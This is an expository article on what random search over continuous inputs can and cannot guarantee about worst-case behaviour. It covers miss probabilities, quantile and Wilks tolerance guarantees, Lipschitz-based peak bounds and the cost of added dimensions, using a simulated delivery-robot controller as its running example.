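# Guarantees on finding worst-case inputs by random search in continuous input spaces

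## The problem of finding the highest value of a function by testing inputs

Global optimisation looks for the highest or lowest value of a function over a whole region, while local optimisation looks only for a point that is better than its neighbours. Random search, one of the oldest global methods, evaluates the function at randomly chosen inputs and keeps the best. *Stochastic Global Optimization*, a survey of the field by Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky (2016), traces the first theoretical study of random search to work by Brooks in 1958 and 1959. Engineers use the same method to look for the conditions under which a machine or a program behaves worst. If the search finds nothing alarming, what they can conclude depends on some distinctions that are easy to blur.

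### The set-up

Let $X$ be the region of possible inputs, each a list of $d$ real numbers, where $d$ is the dimension of $X$. The region is continuous, so it contains infinitely many inputs. The objective $f$ assigns each input a number measuring harm, error or cost, so higher is worse. Nobody has a usable formula for $f$, so the only way to learn about it is to choose an input $x$, run the system and read off $f(x)$, which counts as one function evaluation. Optimisers call such an objective a black box. The maximum $f^*$ is the highest value that $f$ takes in $X$, and a worst-case input is any input, possibly one of several, at which $f$ reaches it.

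For example, a small delivery robot might have a controller that steers and brakes according to five sensor readings: the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle, the obstacle's bearing, the speed at which it approaches, and the slope of the ground. If each reading is scaled to run from 0 to 1, $X$ is a five-dimensional cube with volume 1. For each evaluation, a tester starts a simulation from five chosen readings, lets the controller drive for ten seconds, and records the smallest gap between robot and obstacle in metres. The gap counts as negative if the two overlap in the simulation. The objective $f$ is minus this gap, so $f(x) = -0.8$ means that the robot came no closer than 80 centimetres to the obstacle, and a positive value means a collision. The inputs with positive values form the failure region, which is the set of inputs on which the system breaks a stated requirement.

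*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes a real search of this sort, in which a neural network drives a simulated car along a track with obstacles. The car's high-dimensional sensor produces far more than five numbers. The search therefore uses as its input a description of the environment at the start of the simulation, which then generates the sensor signal. Choosing $X$ is thus part of the problem, and a guarantee applies only to inputs in $X$.

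Most of the literature is about minimisation. Its results also apply to maximisation after a change of sign, because the highest value of $f$ is minus the lowest value of $-f$ and both occur at the same inputs. The change of sign preserves distances between values, so if $f(x)$ is within 0.05 of the maximum of $f$, then $-f(x)$ is within 0.05 of the minimum of $-f$.

### Why the target has to be a set

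Draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that it falls in a given interval is the interval's width, and a single point has width zero. In the robot's cube, a small cube of side $w$ around the worst-case input has probability $w^5$, which goes to zero as $w$ does. A million draws only add up a million zeros. (A computer stores finitely many numbers, so in practice the chance is not literally zero. With 53 random bits per reading it is about $10^{-80}$ per draw.)

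This usually does no harm, since inputs close to the worst one are nearly as bad, but it can matter when the highest value is an isolated spike. *Minimization by Random Search Techniques* (Solis and Wets, 1981) gives an example. With the sign reversed for maximisation, the function is $f(x) = -x^2$ everywhere except at $x = 1$, where $f(1) = 10$. The maximum is 10, but if a search never tests exactly $x = 1$, the best value it finds will approach 0. Software can contain similar spikes. For example, the robot's controller might have a special branch for a slope reading of exactly 0, which the sensor also sends as a fault code. Random draws from a continuous range will practically never trigger that branch.

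Solis and Wets deal with the difficulty by lowering the target to what may be called the essential maximum, the smallest value that $f$ exceeds only on a set of zero volume. If $f$ is continuous and $X$ has no isolated points or thin whiskers, the essential maximum equals the ordinary maximum.

Every guarantee for random search therefore concerns a set of inputs with some volume. For a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the near-optimal set contains all inputs with $f(x) \ge f^* - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, these are the readings that produce a gap within five centimetres of the robot's worst possible gap. The peak size $p$ is the probability that one random draw lands in this set. Under uniform sampling, $p$ is the set's share of the volume of $X$, as in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022). Pure random search draws $n$ inputs independently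 from one fixed distribution. The miss probability $\delta$ is the probability that none of them lies in the near-optimal set, which is $(1-p)^n$.

An input is near-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If $f$ has two peaks of similar height, such an input can lie at the other end of $X$ from the worst-case input. Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky therefore treat closeness in value and closeness in location as separate targets, each with its own probability of a hit. The value is enough for someone who only wants to know how severe the worst case is, but someone who wants to repair the controller would also like the location.

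### Four claims that a search might support

Suppose the testers run 299 random inputs and the worst result is $f = -0.8$. They might want to make at least four claims.

1. Eventual convergence: if testing went on for ever, the best value found would approach the maximum.
2. Near-optimality after $n$ evaluations: with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the 299 inputs lies in the near-optimal set, so the true worst gap is at most $\varepsilon$ smaller than the one on record.
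3. A quantile guarantee: with 95% confidence, at most 1% of inputs bring the robot closer than 80 centimetres.
4. A universal bound: no input brings the robot closer than 80 centimetres.

Random search eventually converges and gives the quantile guarantee with almost no assumptions. Guaranteeing a near-optimal result requires a lower bound on $p$, and a bound that holds for all inputs requires a proof about how $f$ behaves between the tested inputs.

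Solis and Wets proved convergence for a very broad class of searches. Their theorem has two main conditions. The search must never replace its best input with a lower-scoring one, and the probability that it never tests a given part of $X$ with positive volume must be zero. Uniform random draws satisfy the second condition, and the theorem assumes very little about $f$. They wrote that, taken alone, constructing such a convergent sequence is "at best of academic interest", because in practice a search has to stop.

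Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky calculated how slowly a random search can converge in the worst case. Their example is a search that, as is commonly recommended, makes a uniform draw at step $j$ with probability $1/j$ and otherwise searches near its best point so far. It converges with probability one, but in the worst case only the uniform draws help, and the first $n$ steps include only about $\ln n$ of them. To hit a ball of radius 0.1 in a three-dimensional unit cube with 90% probability, this search may need about $10^{238}$ steps, while pure random search needs about 550 draws by the same formulas. The same convergence theorem applies to both methods. Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky conclude that uniform pure random search is the fastest random method in the worst case, unless the search uses an assumption about the regularity of $f$.

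Convergence is also harder when the evaluations are noisy, because the highest recorded value may be due to noise. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) recovers convergence with probability one by combining running averages of the measurements with a threshold. Random search therefore eventually succeeds on more problems, but its success within a given budget still depends on the size of the peak.

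The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) gives the probability that random search finds a near-optimal input within $n$ evaluations. The formula has one unknown, the chance $p$ that a single draw lands in the near-optimal set. Solis and Wets derive a stopping rule from a lower bound on $p$, but remark that "we seldom know" such a bound when random search is needed. The 299 results do not provide one, because several scores near $-0.8$ could come from the top of a broad peak or from the shoulder below a narrow one, and telling these apart would require already knowing $f^*$. A limit on how fast $f$ can change, the Lipschitz constant $L$, does give a lower bound on $p$, but someone has to prove or assume that limit.

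The quantile guarantee holds whatever $f$ looks like, because it concerns a group of inputs whose size is fixed by definition. A random draw has a 1% chance of landing in the worst 1% of inputs, those with the highest values of $f$. The probability that 299 draws all miss this group is $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. If at least one draw hits it, then at most 1% of inputs score higher than the worst result found. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits the result to Khargonekar and Tikku and, independently, to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) restates it as a theorem with no smoothness condition on $f$. The number of draws depends only on the two chosen percentages, so a robot with five thousand sensors needs the same 299 draws as a robot with five.

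The testers still don't know how bad the remaining 1% is. *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) warns that, even with this bound, the sampled worst case need not be close to the true one. The robot might pass 80 centimetres clear on 99% of inputs and crash on one in a million. Inputs in the 1% may also occur often. If the readings in service followed the test distribution and the controller took ten a second, one reading every ten seconds would fall in the 1% on average. If the readings followed a different distribution, the 1% figure would no longer apply.

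*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) applies a version of the guarantee to model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the system. The threshold is the $r$-th worst of the sampled results, which makes the bound less conservative but requires more experiments. The paper also notes that with several performance measures, the guarantee holds for each one separately, so a new run may not meet every threshold. For the robot, a 1% bound on close passes and a 1% bound on hard braking could leave 2% of inputs violating one or the other.

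Evaluations alone cannot give a universal bound, however many there are. Solis and Wets report an argument for this by Dixon. After any finite number of evaluations, some patch of $X$ with positive volume contains no tested point. One can redefine $f$ inside that patch, joining the new piece smoothly to the old, so that the global optimum lies there and every recorded value is unchanged. The argument works even for twice continuously differentiable functions, so knowing only that $f$ is smooth does not help. A bound requires a number, such as $L$, that limits how high $f$ can rise inside the patch.

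### Grid search, gradient ascent and formal verification

Grid search replaces the random draws with a regular lattice. The tester picks a few equally spaced values for each coordinate and evaluates $f$ at every combination, so the number of points multiplies with each added coordinate, as Alamo and colleagues note for grids of controller settings. Ten values for each of the robot's five readings require 100,000 evaluations; twenty readings would require $10^{20}$. But a grid leaves no accidental gaps. With ten values per reading, every input in the robot's cube lies within 0.125 of a tested one, which gives a universal bound if $L$ is known. Koltchinskii, Abdallah and colleagues, in *Statistical Learning Control of Uncertain Systems*, consider random sampling more efficient than gridding but still computationally demanding for some questions. They recount that the control theorist Vidyasagar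 calculated that guaranteeing one controller design would take more than 2 million samples, then used 200 and acknowledged that the guarantee no longer held. Devroye (1978) attributes the heavy computation in both grid search and crude random search to their failure to use earlier results to decide where to look next.

Gradient ascent starts at one input and repeatedly steps in the direction in which $f$ rises most steeply, stopping where $f$ is flat. This is far quicker than sampling when the slope of $f$ is available and there is a single peak. If there are several peaks, it climbs whichever one it started on, which may not be the highest. Solis and Wets observe that for any such local method, it is not hard to construct a function that traps it away from the optimum. The usual remedy is to restart the climb from many random inputs, and in their experiments a combination of this kind gave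 the best results throughout. With restarts, a random start no longer has to land in the near-optimal set, only somewhere on the slopes that lead up to it. Those slopes may cover a much larger region than the near-optimal set or one that is hardly larger, and the tester seldom knows which.

Formal verification proves that a requirement holds for every input in $X$, including untested ones. A typical proof divides $X$ into boxes and uses the system's internal equations to derive an upper bound on $f$ over each box. If every bound for the robot is below zero, no input in $X$ leads to a simulated collision. *D4+* (2025), a paper on adversarial driving manoeuvres, notes that such methods usually scale poorly with the size of the system, and contrasts them with falsification, the search for an input that breaks the requirement. One such input refutes a universal bound, so random search can disprove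 the claim that the robot never collides but cannot prove it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) says that verification may be impossible for complex autonomous systems. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes the move to black-box testing as giving up formal guarantees for scalability, because methods that worked on small neural networks did not extend to the large ones used in practice.

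## The chance of missing a peak under uniform random sampling

Random search cannot rule out an untested disaster, but its chance of missing a peak of a given size follows from elementary probability. One uniform draw misses the near-optimal set with probability $1-p$. Because the draws are independent, the second also misses with probability $1-p$, whatever the first one did, so both miss with probability $(1-p)^2$. After $n$ draws the miss probability is

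$$\delta = (1-p)^n.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives the number of draws that brings the miss probability down to a chosen $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-p)\bigr)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. The shape of the near-optimal set plays no part. It can be a single lump, a thin ribbon or a thousand scattered specks, and only its total volume counts. The dimension of $X$ does not appear either, though it has a great deal to do with how small $p$ is.

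### How many draws a peak of a given size requires

Suppose the near-optimal set takes up a thousandth of the delivery robot's five-dimensional cube of readings. For a 99% chance of testing at least one input in that set, the testers need $4.60517 / 0.0010005 = 4602.9$ draws, which rounds up to 4,603. If the set takes up a millionth of the cube, they need about 4.6 million.

| Peak size $p$ | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 0.000001$ |
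|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 13,815,504 |

The pattern follows from a simpler bound. Since $1-p \le e^{-p}$, the chance of a miss satisfies $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$, so $n = \ln(1/\delta)/p$ draws, rounded up, are always enough. For $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this gives 4,606, three more than necessary. The required number of draws grows in proportion to $1/p$ but only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Cutting the risk of a miss from 1% to one in a million triples the number of draws, while a peak a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as many. If each simulation lasts one second, 4,603 of them take 77 minutes and 4.6 million take 53 days.

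If a peak covers a thousandth of the space, 1,000 uniform random draws all miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The draws hit it once on average, but some sets of 1,000 hit it two or three times and others not at all.

The calculation also fails if the draws are not independent. Suppose the testers record 46 simulated drives and take 100 readings from each, for 4,600 inputs. Neighbouring readings within a drive are nearly the same, so if one misses the peak, the others probably miss it too. At the extreme, all the readings from a drive hit or miss together. The testers then have only 46 independent draws and about a 95% chance of missing a peak of size 0.001.

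The argument goes back to Brooks (1958), in *A Discussion of Random Methods for Seeking Maxima*, a paper on the design of experiments. He showed that simple probability gives the exact number of trials needed in many kinds of experiment, though that number can be large. A year later, in *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods*, Brooks (1959) tried several methods on problems with two adjustable factors. Factorial designs, which test combinations of preset levels, did better than random ones, and methods that used earlier results to choose the next trial did better than both. A grid over two factors needs few trials, so the advantage of factorial designs over random ones does not carry over to problems with twenty factors.

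The formula requires $p$, which testers usually don't know. Törn, in *Elements of Global Optimization Methods*, suggests assuming a minimum size, and describes this as a decision about how ambitious the search should be. The testers can then say that if the peak covers at least a thousandth of $X$, 4,603 draws had at least a 99% chance of hitting it. This claim requires no knowledge of $f$, but it doesn't cover smaller peaks. To remove the condition, they would need a lower bound on $p$, for instance from a limit on how fast $f$ can change.

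Törn's target is the region of attraction, the set of starting points from which a local search reaches the best point, rather than the near-optimal set. The same formula applies with $p$ as the share of $X$ that this region covers. If the region of attraction covers 5% of the robot's cube and the near-optimal set 0.001%, then 90 random starts, each followed by a successful local climb, are as likely to reach the near-optimal set as about 460,000 plain draws. Each climb takes many evaluations, but usually far fewer than the roughly 5,000 that would cancel this advantage.

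### Several peaks that must all be found

The robot may have several separate weaknesses, such as a blind spot on steep slopes and another for obstacles approaching from the left. Testers who want to repair all of them need at least one draw in each peak. Let there be $k$ peaks with sizes $p_1, \dots, p_k$. The probability of missing peak $i$ is $(1-p_i)^n$, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule that mathematicians call the union bound. Hence

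$$P(\text{at least one peak missed}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1-p_i)^n \le k(1-p)^n,$$

where $p$ is now the size of the smallest peak. To keep this below $\delta$, the testers replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(k/\delta)$ in the sample-size formula.

By the union bound, 6,905 draws are enough for a 99% chance of hitting all of ten peaks of size 0.001, compared with 4,603 for one such peak and 9,206 for a hundred. The number of draws therefore depends largely on the size of the smallest peak and much less on the number of peaks. The union bound is close to exact here. For ten peaks that do not overlap, the exact probability of missing at least one after 6,905 draws is about 0.00995, against a bound of 0.01.

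Hitting at least one of the ten peaks takes far fewer draws. Together they cover a hundredth of $X$, so 459 draws give a 99% chance. A search that reports only its best result can therefore look successful after 459 draws while most of the weaknesses remain unsampled. The testers also have to keep all the results, since the best one reveals at most one peak, and assume a value for $k$, because they can't tell from the draws how many peaks they have missed.

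### Sampling from a non-uniform distribution

Nothing in the derivation requires the draws to be uniform. If they come from a distribution with density $g$, then $p$ becomes the probability that this distribution gives to the near-optimal set $A$,

$$p = \int_A g(x)\,dx,$$

and the rest of the calculation stays as it was.

Suppose the testers suspect that the controller fails when an obstacle is close. They draw half of their inputs from the whole cube and half from the tenth of it where the obstacle is closest. A peak with a volume of 0.001 that lies entirely in that tenth now has $p = 0.0005 + 0.005 = 0.0055$, and 835 draws give a 99% chance of hitting it. If the suspicion is wrong and the peak lies elsewhere, $p$ is 0.0005 and the same chance takes 9,209 draws. Compared with uniform sampling, the testers need 5.5 times fewer draws if they are right and only twice as many if they are wrong,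 because half of the draws still cover the whole cube. If all the draws came from the suspected tenth, a peak outside it would have $p = 0$ and could never be found.

Such a search can settle on the wrong answer without any sign of error. *Random Search Under Additive Noise*, by Devroye and Krzyzak, therefore defines the target of a search as the best value over the inputs that its sampling distribution can produce. The same concern applies to inputs drawn from records of normal service. A peak that fills a thousandth of the cube might account for one service reading in ten million, and the sample-size formula then needs the one-in-ten-million figure.

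Uniform sampling is the safe choice when there is no suspicion about where the failures are. Bai, Tempo and Fu proved a version of this for functions with a known Lipschitz constant in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*. Of the distributions they considered, none needs fewer draws than the uniform one to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, with a given confidence, for every function in that class. A density on a cube of volume 1 must average 1, so any non-uniform density falls below 1 somewhere. If a function's only peak is there, the peak receives less probability than its volume. Because the result concerns the worst-case function, it is not a reason to ignore real knowledge of where the failures are.

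### Why eventual success gives no guarantee after n draws

The convergence theorem of Solis and Wets covers searches whose sampling distribution changes from step to step. Let $\mu_k(A)$ be the probability that draw $k$ lands in a set $A$. In symbols, their condition that no set $A$ of positive volume stays untested for ever is

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\mu_k(A)\bigr) = 0.$$

The proof is short. The search never replaces its best input with a worse one, so it can be outside the near-optimal set after $n$ steps only if every draw has missed that set. The probability of that is at most the product of the first $n$ factors, which goes to zero. Under uniform sampling each factor is $1-p$, so the product is $(1-p)^n$. Solis and Wets call the theorem "rather trivial" and remark that many published convergence proofs are complicated versions of it.

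*Stochastic Search for the Maximum of a Function*, a 1953 National Bureau of Standards report by E. W. Barankin, gives an earlier form of the argument. Barankin assumed that the domain is a finite set of points, arguing that this reflects how computers work. If the search picks each point it has not yet ruled out with probability at least $c_j$ at step $j$, then the chance of never finding the maximum is at most the product of the factors $1-c_j$. The search converges with probability one if the sum of the $c_j$ is infinite.

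These theorems give no guarantee after a fixed number of draws because the $n$ needed depends on the peak size $p$. For any $p$ above zero, a large enough $n$ makes $(1-p)^n$ as small as one likes. But no $n$ is large enough for all peak sizes, since a small enough $p$ always brings $(1-p)^n$ as close to 1 as one likes. After a million draws, the chance of having missed a peak of size $10^{-8}$ is still 99%. A hundred million draws reduce that chance to 37%, but the chance of having missed a peak of size $10^{-10}$ is then still 99%.

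The theorem also applies to a search that tests one fixed input a billion times before it begins to draw uniformly. For any set that excludes the fixed input, the first billion factors in the product equal 1, and the later ones still drive the product to zero. But a tester who stops after a billion evaluations has learned the value of $f$ at only one point.

### The same formula with no assumption about the peak

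So far $p$ has been an unknown property of $f$. In the quantile guarantee, the testers choose $p$, and the target is the fraction $p$ of $X$ with the highest values of $f$. All $n$ draws miss this target with probability $(1-p)^n$, so for any $f$, the probability that more than a fraction $p$ of inputs have higher values than the best draw is at most $(1-p)^n$.

With $p = \delta = 0.01$, the guarantee requires 459 draws. If the robot's smallest gap in 459 random simulations is 80 centimetres, the testers can state with 99% confidence that the robot comes closer than 80 centimetres on at most 1% of inputs. The 299 draws they started with supported the same statement with 95% confidence. The confidence applies to the procedure, meaning that if many teams each ran 459 fresh simulations, at most about one in a hundred would make a false statement of this kind.

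When no two inputs tie, the probability is exactly $(1-p)^n$, so fewer draws would not support the claim. Devroye and Krzyzak describe the whole distribution of the fraction of inputs that beat the best draw. For large $n$, this fraction behaves like $E/n$, where $E$ is an exponential random variable with mean 1. They call the universality of this result "both appealing and limiting". After 459 draws, the fraction is about 0.2% on average, and the guarantee's 1% allows for unlucky draws.

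The chance that at least one guarantee fails can grow with the number of guarantees. Suppose the testers run 459 simulations on each of ten controllers and pick the one with the best record. Each guarantee fails with a probability of up to 1%, so by the union bound the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%, and the controller they pick may just have had lucky draws. To keep that chance to at most 1%, they can set $\delta = 0.001$ for each controller, which requires 688 simulations per controller.

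#### Wilks's tolerance limits

The statistician Samuel Wilks arrived at the same calculation through a manufacturing problem. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of quality control, had asked for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. Wilks responded with tolerance limits, which he described in work published in 1942. A tolerance limit is a value, calculated from a sample, below which at least a stated share of the population lies, with a stated confidence. If the limit is the largest of $n$ measurements and the share is $\gamma$, the confidence is $1-\gamma^n$. Setting $\gamma = 1-p$ gives the same quantile guarantee.

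Nuclear engineers use the method for computer models of reactor accidents. They run the model on randomly drawn values of the uncertain inputs and take the most extreme output, such as the highest temperature, as the limit. They need 59 runs to be 95% confident that the limit covers at least 95% of possible outputs, however many inputs the model has. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe this as a common approach in the industry. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a 2019 article from Sandia National Laboratories, the method is popular because it is simple and fits well into established regulatory frameworks.

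#### Sample bounds for control systems

Control engineers want to know whether a controller keeps working over the whole range of unknown physical parameters, such as the mass of a robot's load or the friction in its wheels. An exact worst-case analysis is difficult when the parameters enter the equations nonlinearly. Bai and colleagues point out that several key problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves them in a manageable time as they grow. This motivated Tempo and colleagues to work out in 1997 how many random parameter values an engineer has to test instead. The randomness comes entirely from the engineer's choice of test values, so the parameter itself can have one definite value, as the mass of a load does.

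Their sample sizes are much smaller than the classical ones. Bai and colleagues make the comparison with the Chernoff bound, which gives the number of samples needed to estimate a probability to within $\pm\varepsilon$:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ this comes to 26,492 draws, against 459. With the larger number, an engineer can fix a threshold in advance and estimate what fraction of inputs lies above it, whether that is 3% or 60%, whereas with 459 draws the threshold has to be the worst result found.

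Bai and colleagues give an example with four uncertain parameters, each ranging from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The system is stable if all the roots of a certain polynomial have negative real parts, so the objective is the largest real part. They drew 4,603 parameter combinations, and the highest value was about $-0.000004$, which is just barely stable. This gives 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. A box around the centre that contains only stable systems would have to be less than 0.02 wide in each direction, so accepting a small risk let them use a box with at least 6.25 million times the volume.

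The same example also shows that the guarantee does not rule out unstable points. A fully stable box has to be so small because the polynomial's constant term vanishes when the first parameter equals 0.01. Zero is then a root, and the system counts as unstable. An entire slice of the sampled box is therefore unstable, which was known before sampling began. The slice has no volume, so all 4,603 draws missed it, and the guarantee is still correct.

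### How far the maximum can lie above the record

Suppose two controllers for the robot behave identically except when all five readings fall inside a small cube with sides of 0.1 and so a volume of 0.00001. Inside the cube, controller A always stays at least 75 centimetres from the obstacle, while controller B drives into the obstacle and overlaps it by half a metre. The testers have a 99.5% chance of missing the cube in 459 random simulations. If they miss it, their records for the two controllers are identical, with a worst value of $-0.8$, say, and they can correctly state for both, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of inputs are worse. Yet the maximum of $f$ is at most $-0.75$ for A and is $0.5$ for B. The records would be the same even if B's crash were ten times as severe. The testers would need about 460,000 draws to have a 99% chance of sampling the cube.

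Pál and Makai (2005) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*. They used a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, as the "unknown" output of a safety code. Its true 95% point, below which 95% of outputs lie, was 27.73. They drew 58 values, one fewer than the 59 used in practice, and the largest was about 45. They then repeated this 1,000 times. The largest value was above the true 95% point in 949 of the 1,000 samples, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But these largest values ranged from 22.62 to 132.27, and 224 of them were higher than the first sample's 45. The guarantee held even though a lognormal distribution has no maximum.

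It is unsurprising that 224 samples exceeded the first one. Before sampling, the first record is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 records, so on average half of the later ones will exceed it. Pál and Makai conclude that the 95/95 method needs a larger safety margin. They propose fixing the permitted limit first and counting how many runs stay below it. At the 95/95 level, their approximate formula requires 99 out of 100 runs to do so. This tests the limit that matters directly, but it too allows rare violations of any size.

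Hallee and Metzroth make the opposite criticism, that the largest of 59 runs tends to overshoot the 95% point substantially and may lead to overly conservative results. Both criticisms are right, because the largest run is usually too high as an estimate of the 95% point and too low as an estimate of the maximum. An analyst who only wants the 95% point can use the second-highest of 93 runs, which gives the same 95/95 guarantee with less scatter. This doesn't help in estimating the maximum, since the second-highest result is below one the analyst has already seen. Estimating how far the maximum lies above the largest run requires a further assumption about how the values are distributed near the maximum.

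## How smoothness and dimension determine the size of the peak

To claim anything about the maximum, the testers need a lower bound on the peak size $p$. The sample-size formula does not provide one, so it has to come from an assumption or a proof about $f$.

### Hiding a higher peak between the tested inputs

More evaluations cannot replace that assumption, because of Dixon's argument that a higher peak can always hide between the tested inputs. A cone is a simple example. If $c$ is an untested input and $r$ is its distance to the nearest tested one, the changed objective is

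$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + H\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\|x-c\|}{r}\right),$$

where $\|x-c\|$ is the straight-line distance between $x$ and $c$. The added cone is zero at distance $r$ and beyond, so it changes no recorded value, and its height $H$ can be a centimetre or a kilometre.

*Index Information Algorithm with Local Tuning for Solving Multidimensional Global Optimization Problems* (2011) likewise states that, without additional information about a minimisation problem, no deterministic or random algorithm can produce a lower bound on the minimum after finitely many evaluations.

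A limit on slope constrains the cone, because the cone rises by $H$ over a distance $r$. In the delivery robot example, a ball of radius 0.229 in five dimensions has a volume of about 0.0033, so 299 of them cannot fill a cube of volume 1. Wherever the testers place their 299 inputs, at least one point of the cube is more than 0.229 from all of them. If the gap can change by at most 5 metres per unit of distance, the gap at that point could still be more than a metre smaller than at the nearest tested input. A record of 80 centimetres therefore does not rule out a collision there, although together with the slope limit it does bound how severe the collision could be.

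### From a Lipschitz constant to a peak size

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Put a worst-case input $x^*$ in place of $y$. Then $f(x) \ge f^* - L\|x-x^*\|$, so every input within a distance $\varepsilon/L$ of $x^*$ has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. The near-optimal set therefore contains a ball of radius $\varepsilon/L$, or as much of it as lies inside $X$. If $X$ is a cube of volume 1 and the whole ball fits, then under uniform sampling

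$$p \ge V_d\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\right)^d, \qquad V_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}.$$

Here $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In five dimensions $V_d$ is about 5.26. The bound includes only one ball around one worst-case input, so the near-optimal set may be much larger.

Suppose the robot's distance reading covers a range of 5 metres. Starting one metre further from the obstacle changes this reading by 0.2 and may leave the gap a metre wider, so $L$ is at least 5. If $L$ is exactly 5, a tolerance of half a metre gives a ball of radius 0.1, and about 87,500 draws give a 99% chance of hitting it. At one simulation per second, that takes a day. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the radius is 0.01 and the same chance requires 8.7 billion draws, which would take 277 years.

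The testers have to get the value of $L$ from outside the tests. If two inputs 0.1 apart have values that differ by 0.4, then $L$ is at least 4, but no number of such pairs can prove that it is at most 5. Some objectives have no finite $L$. If the robot's controller switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, a tiny change in one reading can make the gap jump. Zhang (2025), in *Depth-first directional search for nonconvex optimization*, notes that a continuous function on a closed and bounded region always has some positive radius within which its values stay within a given tolerance, but the testers can't determine the size of that radius from continuity alone.

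#### Worst cases on the boundary

If the worst-case input lies on a face of the cube, half of the ball falls outside. At a corner only the fraction $1/2^d$ remains, because every one of the $d$ readings can move in just one direction. As long as the radius is at most 1, no position is worse than a corner, so

$$p \ge V_d\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}\right)^d$$

holds wherever the maximum is. For the robot, the factor is 32, and the half-metre guarantee takes 2.8 million draws instead of 87,500. In twenty dimensions the factor is about a million.

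The worst case could plausibly be at a corner. The robot may well do worst at top speed on the steepest slope, with the obstacle as close as possible and approaching as fast as possible. Even a worst case at a random position is often too near a face for the whole ball to fit. The inputs at least 0.1 from every face form a cube with side 0.8, which contains 33% of the volume in five dimensions but 1.2% in twenty.

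#### Pointed and rounded peaks

The Lipschitz bound prepares for the worst shape, a cone that falls away from the maximum at the full slope $L$ in all directions. A smooth function is flat at the top of an interior peak, so its near-optimal set is wider. Suppose that the second derivative of $f$ in any direction is never more than $M$ in size. At an interior maximum the slope is zero, and

$$f(x) \ge f^* - \frac{M}{2}\|x-x^*\|^2.$$

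The near-optimal set then contains a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/M}$, and $p$ is at least $V_d(2\varepsilon/M)^{d/2}$ if the ball fits inside the input space. The exponent of $\varepsilon$ is $d/2$ instead of $d$.

A pointed peak might fall by the distance from the top, and a rounded one by the square of that distance. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the near-optimal ball then has a radius of 0.01 for the pointed peak and 0.1 for the rounded one. In five dimensions, a 99% chance of hitting the ball takes 8.7 billion draws for the pointed peak and 87,500 for the rounded one. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller multiplies these numbers by $10^{10}$ and $10^5$, respectively.

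The robot's objective $f$ is less smooth than this argument seems to require, since it can have kinks where the moment of closest approach jumps from one part of the drive to another. But $f$ is the maximum of many functions, one for each moment, and taking the maximum of smooth functions can create sharp valleys but not sharp peaks. If the gap at each fixed moment varies smoothly with the readings, the rounded bound therefore still holds at an interior maximum. At a maximum on the boundary, $f$ can still be sloping upwards towards the outside, which makes the near-optimal set thinner. If the maximum lies in the interior of a single face, only one direction has such a slope, and the exponent is $(d+1)/2$. If it lies at a corner and $f$ falls at a steady rate along all $d$ edges, the exponent is $d$ again.

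### The cost of each added dimension

The table is for a radius of 0.1 and a 1% chance of a miss, assuming that the whole ball fits in the cube. The last column instead gives the radius of the ball that a million draws hit with 99% probability, according to the same formula.

| Dimension $d$ | Volume of a ball of radius 0.1 | Draws needed | Radius for a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 145 | 0.0012 |
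| 3 | 0.0042 | 1,098 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.000053 | 87,500 | 0.061 |
| 10 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | $1.8\times10^{10}$ | 0.27 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-22}$ | $1.8\times10^{22}$ | 0.65 |

A ball of radius 0.1 spans a fifth of the cube in each direction, so it fits in a box of volume $0.2^d$. In high dimensions it also fills a smaller fraction of that box, since $V_d$ falls from 5.26 at $d=5$ to 0.026 at $d=20$. A computer running a million simulations per second would finish the ten-dimensional search in five hours, but the twenty-dimensional one would still take more than 500 million years.

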